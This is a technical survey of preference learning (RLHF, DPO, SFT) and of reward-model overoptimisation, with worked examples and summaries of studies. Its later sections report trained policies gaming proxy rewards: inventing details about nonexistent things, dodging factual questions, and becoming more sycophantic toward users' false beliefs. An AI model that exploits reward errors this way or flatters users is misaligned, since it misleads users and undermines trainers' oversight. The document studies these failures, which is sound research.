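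Each training step raises the odds of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The loss doesn't fix either answer's probability, so the preferred answer can become less likely if the rejected one's probability falls further. The step is larger when the implicit rewards rank the pair in the wrong order than when they rank it correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

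In DPO, the policy therefore also serves as the reward model. This avoids training a separate reward model and running reinforcement learning, but it doesn't correct errors in the comparisons. If annotators share a preference for long answers, that preference biases the implicit reward too.

### When the two routes agree and when they don't

Swamy and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, RLHF with a separate reward model returns the same policy as DPO, which has none. This holds however few comparisons there are and whichever answers they cover. The main assumption is that the reward model and the policy's implicit reward can represent exactly the same set of scoring functions. Both optimisations must also reach their exact optimum. In the version with a reference policy, the network must also be able to represent the best-fitting policy out of all possible policies.

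The reason is that maximum-likelihood estimation gives the same answer whichever of two equivalent descriptions it fits to the data. A surveyor who estimates the side of a square field this way and squares the result would get the same area by estimating it directly from the same measurements. A reward function and its best policy are equivalent in the same way.

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) allow the models to be *misspecified*, meaning that they can't represent the truth at any setting of their weights. They assume unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation, and measure success by the KL-penalised objective under the true scores.

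| | The policy network can represent the best policy | The policy network cannot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The reward model can represent the true scores** | RLHF and DPO both reach the best policy | RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes better |
| **The reward model cannot** | DPO does at least as well as RLHF, and sometimes better | Either can win; they tie if both can represent the same scoring functions |

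*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with a good reward model and a limited policy. The three possible answers, A, B and C, have true scores of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one adjustable number, $\theta$, and gives the answers probabilities in the ratio $e^{\theta} : e^{-\theta} : 1$. It starts at $\theta=0$, where all three are equally likely. Raising $\theta$ makes A more likely and B less likely.

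Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. With $\beta=1$, DPO matches A's implicit lead over C to the true lead of one point, which gives $\theta=1$. The probability of A doubles to 67%, while that of B, the best answer, falls from 33% to 9%. The average true score drops from 2 to 1.85, even though every label follows the Bradley-Terry rule and the number of labels is unlimited. A reward model that can score each answer separately would recover the true scores. Reinforcement learning would then set $\theta$ close to $-1$, which would raise the probability of B to 67% and the average true score to 2.42.

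DPO fails here because the same weights have to fit the comparisons and produce the answers. Even with perfect data, its result depends on which pairs people compared. If most comparisons had been between A and B, DPO would have set $\theta$ to $-0.5$, which is at least in the right direction. Gopalan and colleagues add auxiliary variables to the DPO loss, so that the policy's weights no longer have to account for all of the misfit, and report better agreement with held-out human preferences.

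The opposite case is a limited reward model and a capable policy. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, analyse it for rewards between 0 and 1. They assume that the reward model is linear in $d_R$ features, and that the logarithm of the policy's probability is linear in $d_P$ features, apart from the normalising term. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error that the best linear reward makes on any answer. Leaving aside coverage, logarithmic factors and the cost of the KL penalty, they bound the policy's shortfall in true score as follows:

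$$\text{RLHF:}\quad O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}\right)+2\varepsilon,\qquad\qquad \text{DPO:}\quad O\!\left(\frac{d_P}{\beta n}\right)+\min\{2\varepsilon,\;O(\beta K)\}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence from the best policy of the assumed form to the ideal one. The error term is $2\varepsilon$ because the reward model can overrate a bad answer and underrate a good one. If $\varepsilon=0.05$, it can misjudge each by 0.05, so the policy can end up with an answer that is 0.1 worse. More comparisons shrink the first RLHF term but not $2\varepsilon$, so $2\varepsilon$ is a bias. With DPO, trainers can lower $\beta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and both DPO terms then go to zero as $n$ grows.

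This advantage of DPO depends on $K$ staying bounded as $\beta$ falls, but a smaller $\beta$ makes the ideal policy more extreme. The $2\varepsilon$ is part of an upper bound, so RLHF may lose less than that in practice.

An error in the Bradley-Terry rule itself affects both routes. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, distinguish this source of misspecification from a reward model that is too simple. For both routes, they split the policy's expected shortfall into a part due to misspecification, which remains however much data is added, and parts due to the variance and bias of the estimate, which shrink with more data. Their method reduces the variance. The best fit of a misspecified model depends on which pairs of answers happened to enter the dataset, and a second, more flexible preference model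 can average over pairs that might have entered it instead. On HH-RLHF, the method's answers won 77–81% of comparisons against those of existing methods. All of that gain comes from reducing noise, since the method doesn't change the misspecification term.

Shi and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using an existing harmlessness scorer as the true reward. They compared RLHF with online DPO, which collects new labels on the policy's own answers.

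- With half of the policy's layers frozen and the true scorer serving as the reward model, RLHF did better.
- With a fully trainable policy and a reward model that could adjust only its last layers, DPO did better.
- With both restricted, DPO again did better, probably because the reward model was the weaker of the two.

The first of these tests favors RLHF because it uses a perfect reward model. It shows how much such a model helps a limited policy, but not whether anyone could train one from comparisons.

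It isn't obvious which case describes real systems. InstructGPT paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy, so on size alone the reward model seems more likely to fall short. But the two networks learn different tasks, and the policy's may be much harder.

### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

A reward model scores a finished answer. A policy writes one token at a time, so it needs to know how promising an unfinished answer is, and that depends on how the rest is likely to go. For a policy trained with a KL penalty, the value of an opening is

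$$\beta\log \mathbb{E}_{\text{endings}\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

Suppose that $\beta=1$ and that a good ending earns 5 points and a bad one earns none. If the reference policy would finish a certain opening well 1% of the time, the opening is worth $\log(0.99+0.01e^5)\approx0.9$ points. If it would finish well 10% of the time, the opening is worth 2.8 points. This difference changes the target for the policy being trained, but not people's preferences or the reward model's task.

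RLHF has to reach this target too. DPO must infer the value of openings from human labels, whereas RLHF can estimate it by writing many answers and scoring them, which takes computing time but no further labels.

Swamy and colleagues argue that RLHF has an advantage because, in many problems, checking a solution is easier than finding one. In a maze, for example, a reward model can learn what a good path is from some comparisons in which paths that reach the exit without crossing a wall are labelled as better than others. Learning a policy directly requires comparisons that determine which way to turn in every cell. If a simple reward model fits the comparisons, RLHF only has to consider policies that are best for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies. RLHF gains by ruling out most policies in advance. This doesn't contradict the data processing inequality, because the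 samples that the policy generates still add no information about preferences.

If the reward model and the policy can represent the same functions, counting those functions gives neither an advantage. Swamy and colleagues therefore also have to assume that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones. This assumption has a good deal of support, but no agreed theory explains it. Their hypothesis predicts that RLHF's advantage will disappear both with unlimited comparisons and on tasks where writing is no harder than judging. Their summarisation experiments agree with the second prediction.

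Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, accept that separate reward models usually generalise better. They dispute one explanation for this, which is that the implicit reward judges poorly because the policy must learn to write good answers in order to recognise them. They prove that a policy can learn to recognise correct answers without learning to write them. It can score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one while raising the total probability of correct answers by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$, so if that probability started out negligible, it can stay negligible.

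Razin and colleagues demonstrated this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check and, as far as anyone knows, hard to find in general. They trained Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, to tell valid routes from invalid ones. As an implicit reward model, it got 99.3% of unseen pairs right, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, but it did not produce any valid routes.

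Razin and colleagues instead attribute the usual gap between implicit and separate reward models to wording. An implicit reward is a sum over the exact tokens of an answer, so raising it for one answer may not affect a paraphrase's reward, or may even lower it. A separate reward model uses the network's internal representation of the whole text, which is similar for texts with similar meanings. They trained both kinds from six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The separate reward models did better on paraphrased and translated answers, but the implicit ones did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were absent from the training data.

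This weakens the simplest version of the generation-verification argument but leaves much of Swamy and colleagues' version intact. They claim that the best *policy* takes more comparisons to learn, so a model that judges routes almost perfectly but can't write one is hardly a counterexample. The result does show that a low DPO loss is poor evidence of a good policy. Reinforcement learning wouldn't necessarily fix the problem either, because it can't reward a valid route until the policy writes one.

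### The case of a sparse reward

Shi and colleagues turn the intuition into a theorem. In their task the policy writes two tokens. The true score depends on $k$ of the first token's $d$ features, where $k$ is much smaller than $d$, plus one feature of the two tokens together. A reward model needs to find only $k$ non-zero weights for the first token. The policy's weights for that token must also reflect which second token is likely to follow, and this spreads them over all $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, the mean squared error of the predicted score gaps is then of the order

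$$\frac{k\log d}{n}\ \text{ for the reward model,}\qquad \frac{d}{n}\ \text{ for DPO.}$$

With $d=1000$ and $k=10$, $k\log d$ is about 69. The reward model's error is therefore smaller by a factor of $1000/69\approx14$, ignoring constants. Equivalently, it needs about one fourteenth as many comparisons for the same accuracy.

That factor is optimistic. Shi and colleagues cite measurements of real reward models in which 4.2–7.5% of the features were enough. For $d=1000$, $k$ is then 42 to 75, and the advantage falls to a factor of 2 to 3.5.

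The rate $k\log d/n$ belongs to a method that is impractical to compute. It limits the number of non-zero weights directly, which in the worst case means searching through the possible sets of features, and there are about $10^{23}$ ways to choose 10 features out of 1,000. The practical alternative penalises the total size of the weights, but its guarantee is only $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. The lower limit on DPO's error holds only once $n$ is at least of the order of $d^2$, or a million comparisons here. With that many comparisons, the practical method's guarantee is 0.008, worse than DPO's rate of 0.001. The practical method may do much better than its guarantee, but the theorem proves an advantage only for the impractical one. The ordinary reward-model loss uses neither method.

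The result shows that an advantage is possible in principle in a two-token task. Shi and colleagues say that their theorems don't carry over directly to longer answers, though they expect the same mechanism to operate there. In their small experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, separate reward models outperformed implicit ones when data were scarce.

Nika and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion by a different argument. If both models can represent the truth and $\beta$ is set to its best value for DPO, the shortfall is of the order $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ for RLHF and $\sqrt{d_P/n}$ for DPO. If the reward takes $d_R = 100$ features to describe and the policy takes $d_P = 10{,}000$, RLHF's shortfall would be about a tenth of DPO's.

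### What supervised fine-tuning gets wrong

These results compare two ways of using pairwise comparisons. SFT has theoretical errors of its own, starting with those that come from the people who write the demonstrations. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a model should know about a misconception that half of people hold, but shouldn't assert it half of the time. SFT pushes the model towards doing so, because the policy with the lowest loss asserts the misconception as often as the demonstrators do.

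Mistakes in demonstrations therefore don't average out the way mistakes in comparisons can. Suppose 70% of demonstrators answer a question correctly and 30% make the same error. The SFT policy will be wrong 30% of the time when it samples its answers, however many demonstrations there are. If people then compare the two answers and choose the correct one 70% of the time, the fitted reward gap is $\ln(7/3)\approx0.85$. Starting from the SFT policy, RLHF with $\beta=0.1$ multiplies the odds of the correct answer by $e^{8.5}$, and the error rate falls to about 1 in 11,000.

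By the same arithmetic, RLHF does worse than SFT when most people are wrong. If only 40% of demonstrators and judges favour the correct answer, SFT produces it 40% of the time, while RLHF produces it about 1% of the time. Trainers can get some of RLHF's sharpening effect without comparisons by always taking the SFT policy's most probable token, which also helps when most people are right and hurts when they are wrong.

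Copying also limits a policy's quality. If a policy reproduces the demonstrators' answers in the right proportions, its average quality is exactly theirs, which is below that of the best demonstrator. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) confirms that imitation methods typically fail to outperform the demonstrator. It also shows that, in theory, rankings help by reducing the learner's uncertainty about the true reward, so that it can extrapolate to behaviour better than any it has seen. The paper's method produces rankings without asking anyone, by adding noise to behaviour learned from the demonstrations and treating the noisier versions as worse. It then fits a reward to the resulting order. Demonstrations can therefore sometimes yield a policy better than the demonstrator when they are used to learn a reward rather than only copied.

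Not every such use helps. One method labels each demonstration as better than the policy's own answer to the same prompt and trains on those pairs. Swamy and colleagues prove that the average training step in a simple version of this method is identical to that of SFT, because the adjustments from the policy's own answers cancel out. Noise injection avoids this result because it adds the assumption that more noise means worse behaviour.

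RLHF can in principle exceed the quality of human demonstrations because people may recognise a good answer that they couldn't have written. But the reward model must then accurately score answers that are better than most of those in its training data, and the coverage problem that Zhu and colleagues describe is most severe for such answers.

### Do mistakes compound?

The best-known theoretical objection to SFT is that early mistakes lead to later ones. Suppose a policy errs on each token with probability 0.001 while the text so far resembles a demonstration, and that every token after the first error is wrong. A 100-token answer will then contain about 5 wrong tokens on average, and a 200-token answer about 19. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of wrong tokens, whereas it would only double if errors did not cause further errors. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior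 Cloning All You Need?*, trace this quadratic growth to a classic analysis of imitation learning and show that it is unavoidable for some losses.

They also show that it is avoidable for the loss that SFT uses. Let $J$ be the average total score of an answer, $R$ the highest possible total, $n$ the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies under consideration. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, and the set of policies includes the demonstrator's, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

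$$J(\text{demonstrator})-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The length of the answer, $H$, doesn't appear in the bound. If people grade an answer as a whole on a fixed scale, the bound is the same for long and short answers. If every token can earn a point, $R$ equals $H$ and the loss grows in proportion to length, not to its square.

The proof treats an entire answer as one object and bounds the chance that the policy departs from the demonstrator anywhere in it. The result relies on the policy using the same weights at every position, as language models do. A longer demonstration gives more evidence about those weights, so the error rate per token falls as answers get longer, whereas the example above held that rate fixed. In Foster and colleagues' experiments on a simulated walker and an Atari game, the learned policy's loss did not grow with length. Their results on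 text generation were broadly similar but less clear.

The assumptions are demanding for language. Human demonstrators don't all write the same thing, and for demonstrators who vary, the guarantee weakens from the order of $1/n$ to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

plus smaller terms. The quantity $\sigma^2$ measures how much the demonstrators' varying choices affect the score. If they differ only in their choice of synonyms, it is close to zero and little changes. If some write much better answers than others, it is large. When every token can earn a point, $\sigma^2$ can be as high as $H^2$, and the number of demonstrations needed grows with the square of the length after all. Foster and colleagues prove that no method of imitation can avoid this in general, even one that lets the learner ask the demonstrator for corrections as it goes.

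Their main bounds also assume that the network can represent the demonstrators' policy exactly, and they leave a thorough study of the case where it can't to later work. In that case, compounding errors may well arise in practice. The usual remedy is to train the policy on its own output so that it learns to recover. This is less convincing for text than for driving, because a car can steer back onto the road, but a language model that can't delete a token has no obvious way to undo one, as Swamy and colleagues observe.

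## Theory and simulation: how optimisation enlarges reward-model errors

A reward model can be right on average and still mislead a policy, because training against it favours the answers it overrates.

Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's average true score and $\hat J(\pi)$ its average score under the reward model. Write $\pi^\star$ for the best policy and $\hat\pi$ for the one that training produces. Adding and subtracting the same two quantities splits the trained policy's shortfall into three terms:

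$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)=\underbrace{J(\pi^\star)-\hat J(\pi^\star)}_{\text{reward error on the best policy}}+\underbrace{\hat J(\pi^\star)-\hat J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{incomplete optimisation}}+\underbrace{\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{overestimation of the chosen policy}}.$$

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, derive a split of this kind for any method that learns from a fixed dataset. The term for incomplete optimisation is positive if training stops too early, and negative if the reward model scores the trained policy above the best one. The two error terms behave differently even when the reward model's errors are pure noise. Errors on the best policy average out to zero over many possible datasets, because that policy doesn't depend on which labels people happened to give. The overestimation of the chosen policy doesn't average out, since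 training picked that policy partly because of the errors in its favour.

Jin and colleagues analyse a remedy called pessimism, which subtracts from each score a margin at least as large as the score's likely error. Zhu and colleagues' cautious policy is based on the same principle. The chosen policy is then no longer overrated, but the best policy may look worse than it is, by up to twice the margin. Jin and colleagues prove that no method can remove the uncertainty about the best policy, because it comes from information missing from the dataset.

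### Independent noise slows progress

Best-of-$n$ sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ answers, shows the overestimation in its simplest form. Suppose that the true quality of a model's answers follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and that the reward model adds an independent error with the same distribution. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$. The highest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.77, so the highest of 16 scores averages $1.77\times\sqrt2\approx2.5$. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average each accounts for half of the highest score. The chosen answer's true quality therefore averages about 1.25, and the reward model overestimates it by the same amount.

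A perfect reward model would have picked an answer worth 1.77, so the shortfall is 0.52. In the decomposition, the reward error on the best choice averages 0, the optimisation term is $1.77-2.50=-0.73$, and the overestimation is 1.25.

More search still helps. With 256 draws, the winner scores about 4.0 and is worth about 2.0. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal distributions. If true quality has variance $V_q$ and the independent error has variance $V_e$, each extra point of score brings

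$$\frac{V_q}{V_q+V_e}$$

points of true quality on average. This fraction is always positive. More comparisons reduce $V_e$ and so raise the fraction, but even a very noisy reward model of this kind never makes the policy worse. If true quality falls while the score keeps rising, something other than independent normal noise must be responsible.

### Errors that reverse it

Extreme reward-model errors may be too common for a KL penalty to control. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a value above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty gives no protection when errors are heavy-tailed. For any heavy-tailed reward, policies exist with an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from the starting policy as small as you like.

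For example, suppose that the chance of an error above $t$ points is $1/t^2$. Errors above 1,000 points then occur in one answer in a million. A policy that writes such an answer one time in 200 gains at least 5 points of reward on average, at a KL divergence of about 0.04 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural). With errors above a million points, the policy needs only one such answer in 200,000 for the same gain, and the divergence is below 0.0001 nats. If the error were standard normal, raising its average by 5 points would require a KL divergence of at least 12.5 nats.

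If the errors are independent of quality, these rare answers are no better than average, so the policy has not improved. Kwa and colleagues also study a simpler kind of optimisation, which keeps only answers scoring above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the true quality of the remaining answers returns to its starting level, because a huge score is almost always due to a huge error. By contrast, when errors are independent and light-tailed and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit.

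The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. They then searched for text that the larger model would overrate. A policy that produced the highest-scoring result 1% of the time would be 13 nats from its starting point and gain less than 0.03 points. These findings make the heavy-tail explanation unlikely for those models, although light-tailed scores don't strictly prove light-tailed errors. According to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), best-of-$n$ avoids the severe form of the failure for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, because the highest reward among $n$ draws grows only as a power of $\log n$.

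The error may instead not be independent, because the reward model overrates answers with a particular trait. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three answers, with true values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The language model writes each of the first two 49% of the time and the third 2% of the time. The reward is 60% true value and 40% a spurious trait. If only the third answer has the trait, with a trait score of 1, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer scores highest. The formula for the best KL-penalised policy gives the following averages.

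| KL weight $\beta$ | Average reward | Average true value | Share of the worst answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.45 | 0.74 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 9% |
| 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 23% |
| 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 86% |

The reward rises throughout the table, while the true value rises and then falls. At first, training mostly moves probability from the mediocre answer to the good one. Once the mediocre answer has almost disappeared, training can raise the reward further only by making the overrated answer more likely. The reward model would have seemed reliable before training, because it ranks the two common answers correctly and the overrated answer is too rare to affect its average accuracy much.

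### How a modest preference becomes a common behaviour

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) give an exact formula for how much optimisation changes the frequency of any trait. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if not, and let $\pi_r$ be the best policy for reward $r$ and KL weight $\beta$. For a given prompt,

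$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_r}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\;e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}.$$

The covariance formula follows from the form of the best policy, which multiplies each answer's probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by the average of that factor. The new frequency of the trait is therefore $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g\,e^{r/\beta}]/\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{r/\beta}]$, and subtracting the old frequency gives the covariance between $g$ and $e^{r/\beta}/\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{r/\beta}]$. The trait becomes more common exactly when answers that have it carry a higher average value of $e^{r/\beta}$ than answers that don't. The *inverse temperature*, $1/\beta$, measures how hard training pushes towards high scores.

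Suppose 20% of a model's answers to users with a false belief flatter the belief and the rest correct it. When people compare one answer of each kind, they pick the flattering one 62% of the time, so the fitted reward gap is $\ln(0.62/0.38)\approx0.5$. If every answer of the same kind gets the same score, RLHF at an inverse temperature of 4 multiplies the odds of flattery by $e^{4\times0.5}\approx7.4$. The odds rise from 0.25 to 1.85, so the share of flattering answers rises from 20% to about 65%.

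Trainers could also use the same comparisons for SFT, by drawing pairs of answers from the model and training it to reproduce the one people chose. In 4% of pairs, both answers flatter the user. Another 32% of pairs are mixed, and the flattering answer wins in 62% of those. After training, the share of flattering answers is therefore $0.04+0.32\times0.62\approx24\%$. The labels are as biased as in RLHF, but a single round of SFT optimises for them only weakly. RLHF at an inverse temperature of 0.45 would also give 24%, and repeating SFT with fresh pairs would pass 65% in the ninth round. The two methods differ here in how strongly they optimise, and stronger optimisation is an advantage for RLHF when people's preferences are sound.

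It can be hard to predict whether optimisation will increase or reduce flattery from how often people prefer it. Shapira and colleagues show that, when a Bradley-Terry model fits people's choices, the average reward gap depends on the average log-odds over mixed pairs, so a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. If flattery wins 55% of the time in nine-tenths of mixed pairs and only 5% of the time in the rest, the average log-odds is about −0.1, and weak optimisation reduces flattery. Strong optimisation can increase it instead, because $e^{r/\beta}$ gives most weight to the highest scores. For example, if corrective answers all score 0, while 99% of flattering answers score −0.5 and 1% score 4, flattery falls at an inverse temperature ($1/\beta$) of 0.5 and rises at 1.

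Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they instructed a model to write 64 agreeing and 64 corrective answers, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then ran best-of-$n$ on a different model's answers. As $n$ grew, sycophancy increased on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher and decreased on the others, as predicted. A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than its SFT version.

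This is good evidence for the mechanism because the researchers sorted the questions by measured gap. It is weaker evidence about how much sycophancy RLHF causes in practice, because they wrote the false beliefs into the questions, and the reward models scored the correction higher on most questions. The theorem also assumes exact optimisation, and the analysis of biased labels assumes unlimited comparisons.

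### Simulations with a gold reward model

Measuring true quality throughout a training run would take a very large number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model in place of people. They took InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised an SFT policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

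The gold score first rose and then fell. Let $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ be the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. The gain in gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

with different values of $a$ and $b$ for each method and reward model. Under the best-of-$n$ formula, the gain peaks at $d=a/2b$ and disappears at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Under the reinforcement-learning formula, it peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and disappears at about 7.4 times the divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$. The formulas are empirical fits, though, and the one for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

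Gao and colleagues attribute $a$ to the loss from independent noise, and $b$ mainly to answers unlike those in the comparisons, where a pattern such as "longer is better" stops holding. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$. Larger policies gained less from optimisation but didn't overoptimise more. The gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion.

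More comparisons raised the gold score and narrowed the gap between the two scores, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the data helped substantially, but training on the same data four times instead of once made no difference. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data size.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model the true scores of answers as independent normal draws with standard deviation $s$. A dataset of $M$ comparisons mentions at most $2M$ answers and carries no information about any others, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of those it mentions. The best of $m$ normal draws is on average at most $s\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean. A KL divergence of $K$ imposes a similar limit of $s\sqrt{2K}$.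 Together these give

$$\text{gain}\;\le\; s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all answers that are suitable for a given prompt. If $p=1$, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling set by the data by only about 24%. The formula also suggests how far to optimise. The KL budget should grow with $\log(pM)$, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats.

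Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score reached with each proxy grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. This form also fitted well when they added random errors that flipped 33.6% of the labels. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and $\sqrt M$ explained 80.3%. The results therefore show that returns diminish sharply, but they do not determine the exact curve. Every prompt had 300 comparisons, so larger datasets also covered more prompts. The experiments only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, whereas reinforcement learning can produce answers that the starting model would almost never write.

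In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies starting from SFT models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. They used the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models as the gold score, and measured how much of the gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in gold score. After 600 steps with a KL penalty, the unmatched share was 41–66%. The gold score levelled off, falling by at most 0.1 standard deviations from its peak. The policies still had higher gold scores than the SFT models they started from, but much of the later training did not raise the gold score.

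Wang and colleagues asked the policies about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist. What the policies had learned depended on the reward model, even though the two proxy reward models, built on Qwen and Llama models, were trained on the same gold-labelled comparisons and were equally accurate on held-out pairs.

| | Invents details about nonexistent things | Leaves factual questions unanswered |
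| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT models | 83% and 95% | 10% and 21% |
| Trained against the Qwen proxy | 97% and 100% | 10% and 10% |
| Trained against the Llama proxy | 17% and 30% | 67% and 98% |

The Qwen proxy scored confident details above honest uncertainty, while the Llama proxy favoured answers that explained how to look something up. Neither proxy consistently scored answers that accepted a user's wrong suggestion higher or lower than answers that didn't, and sycophancy stayed about as common as before. This agrees with the covariance formula, which predicts no change in a trait unrelated to the reward. The gold models did score sycophantic answers lower, so the error arose because the proxies failed to learn this penalty from the comparisons, not because the labels were biased.

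### What a gold reward can't show

A gold reward model defines true quality in these simulations, so they measure only the error that the proxy adds to its labels and leave out any difference between those labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their study. If human annotators tend to prefer flattering answers, a gold model trained on their choices will probably give such answers higher scores, and its score will rise as answers become more flattering.

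Even that measurement may not apply to human judgements. A proxy and its gold model are both language models, often with similar training data, so they may make the same mistakes, which would hide some of the overoptimisation. The gold model is also least reliable on the unusual answers that optimisation produces, so a fall in its score there may not mean a fall in quality. Wang and colleagues checked the gold score against language-model judges from another family, which agreed with it on about 86% of pairs. This only partly addresses the problem, because those judges are not people.

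Researchers can use human labels to test for over-optimisation without a gold model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which Bai and colleagues split a set of human comparisons in two, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one of the models. Both models' scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved further from its starting point. This method detects errors that differ between the two halves of the data but misses any bias common to both.

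### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that don't train a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. IPO aims for a fixed gap between the implicit rewards of the two answers, while SLiC stops widening the gap once it is large enough. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the policy moved further from its starting point, its win rate rose and then fell. With a weak KL constraint, the best results often came after training on only a quarter of the data. The smallest model overoptimised most, and the largest showed little or no decline when trained with IPO.

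Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. A quadratic curve in $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ fitted about as well as the formula, so the fit isn't evidence for that formula in particular.

The cause differs somewhat from that in RLHF, because a DPO policy doesn't write answers during training and so can't search for overrated ones. Its loss depends only on the answers in the comparisons, which leaves the probabilities of all others largely undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, where one person prefers A to B and another prefers B to A. The loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely, so a policy that always writes C, which nobody has judged, does as well as one that splits its output between A and B. In a small simulated task, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial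 probability to sequences outside the data. In the summarisation experiments, the training loss and the accuracy of the implicit reward were poor predictors of which policies would win.

### KL penalties, ensembles and fresh comparisons

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, and so how far it can go past the peak. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with and without the penalty had the same gold score at a given KL divergence, so the penalty had the same effect on that score as stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Wang and colleagues credit the penalty for the levelling-off in their runs, and saw a larger decline in an exploratory run with a weaker penalty. Both results are consistent with the penalty limiting the damage without directing the policy towards better answers.

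A penalty on distance from the starting policy is a poor defence against a bias that favours common answers, because a small change in the policy can make those answers much more frequent. In the flattery example, raising the rate of flattery from 20% to 65% moves the policy only 0.47 nats. A stronger penalty would reduce this increase, but also equally reduce any improvement that depends on a reward gap of the same size.

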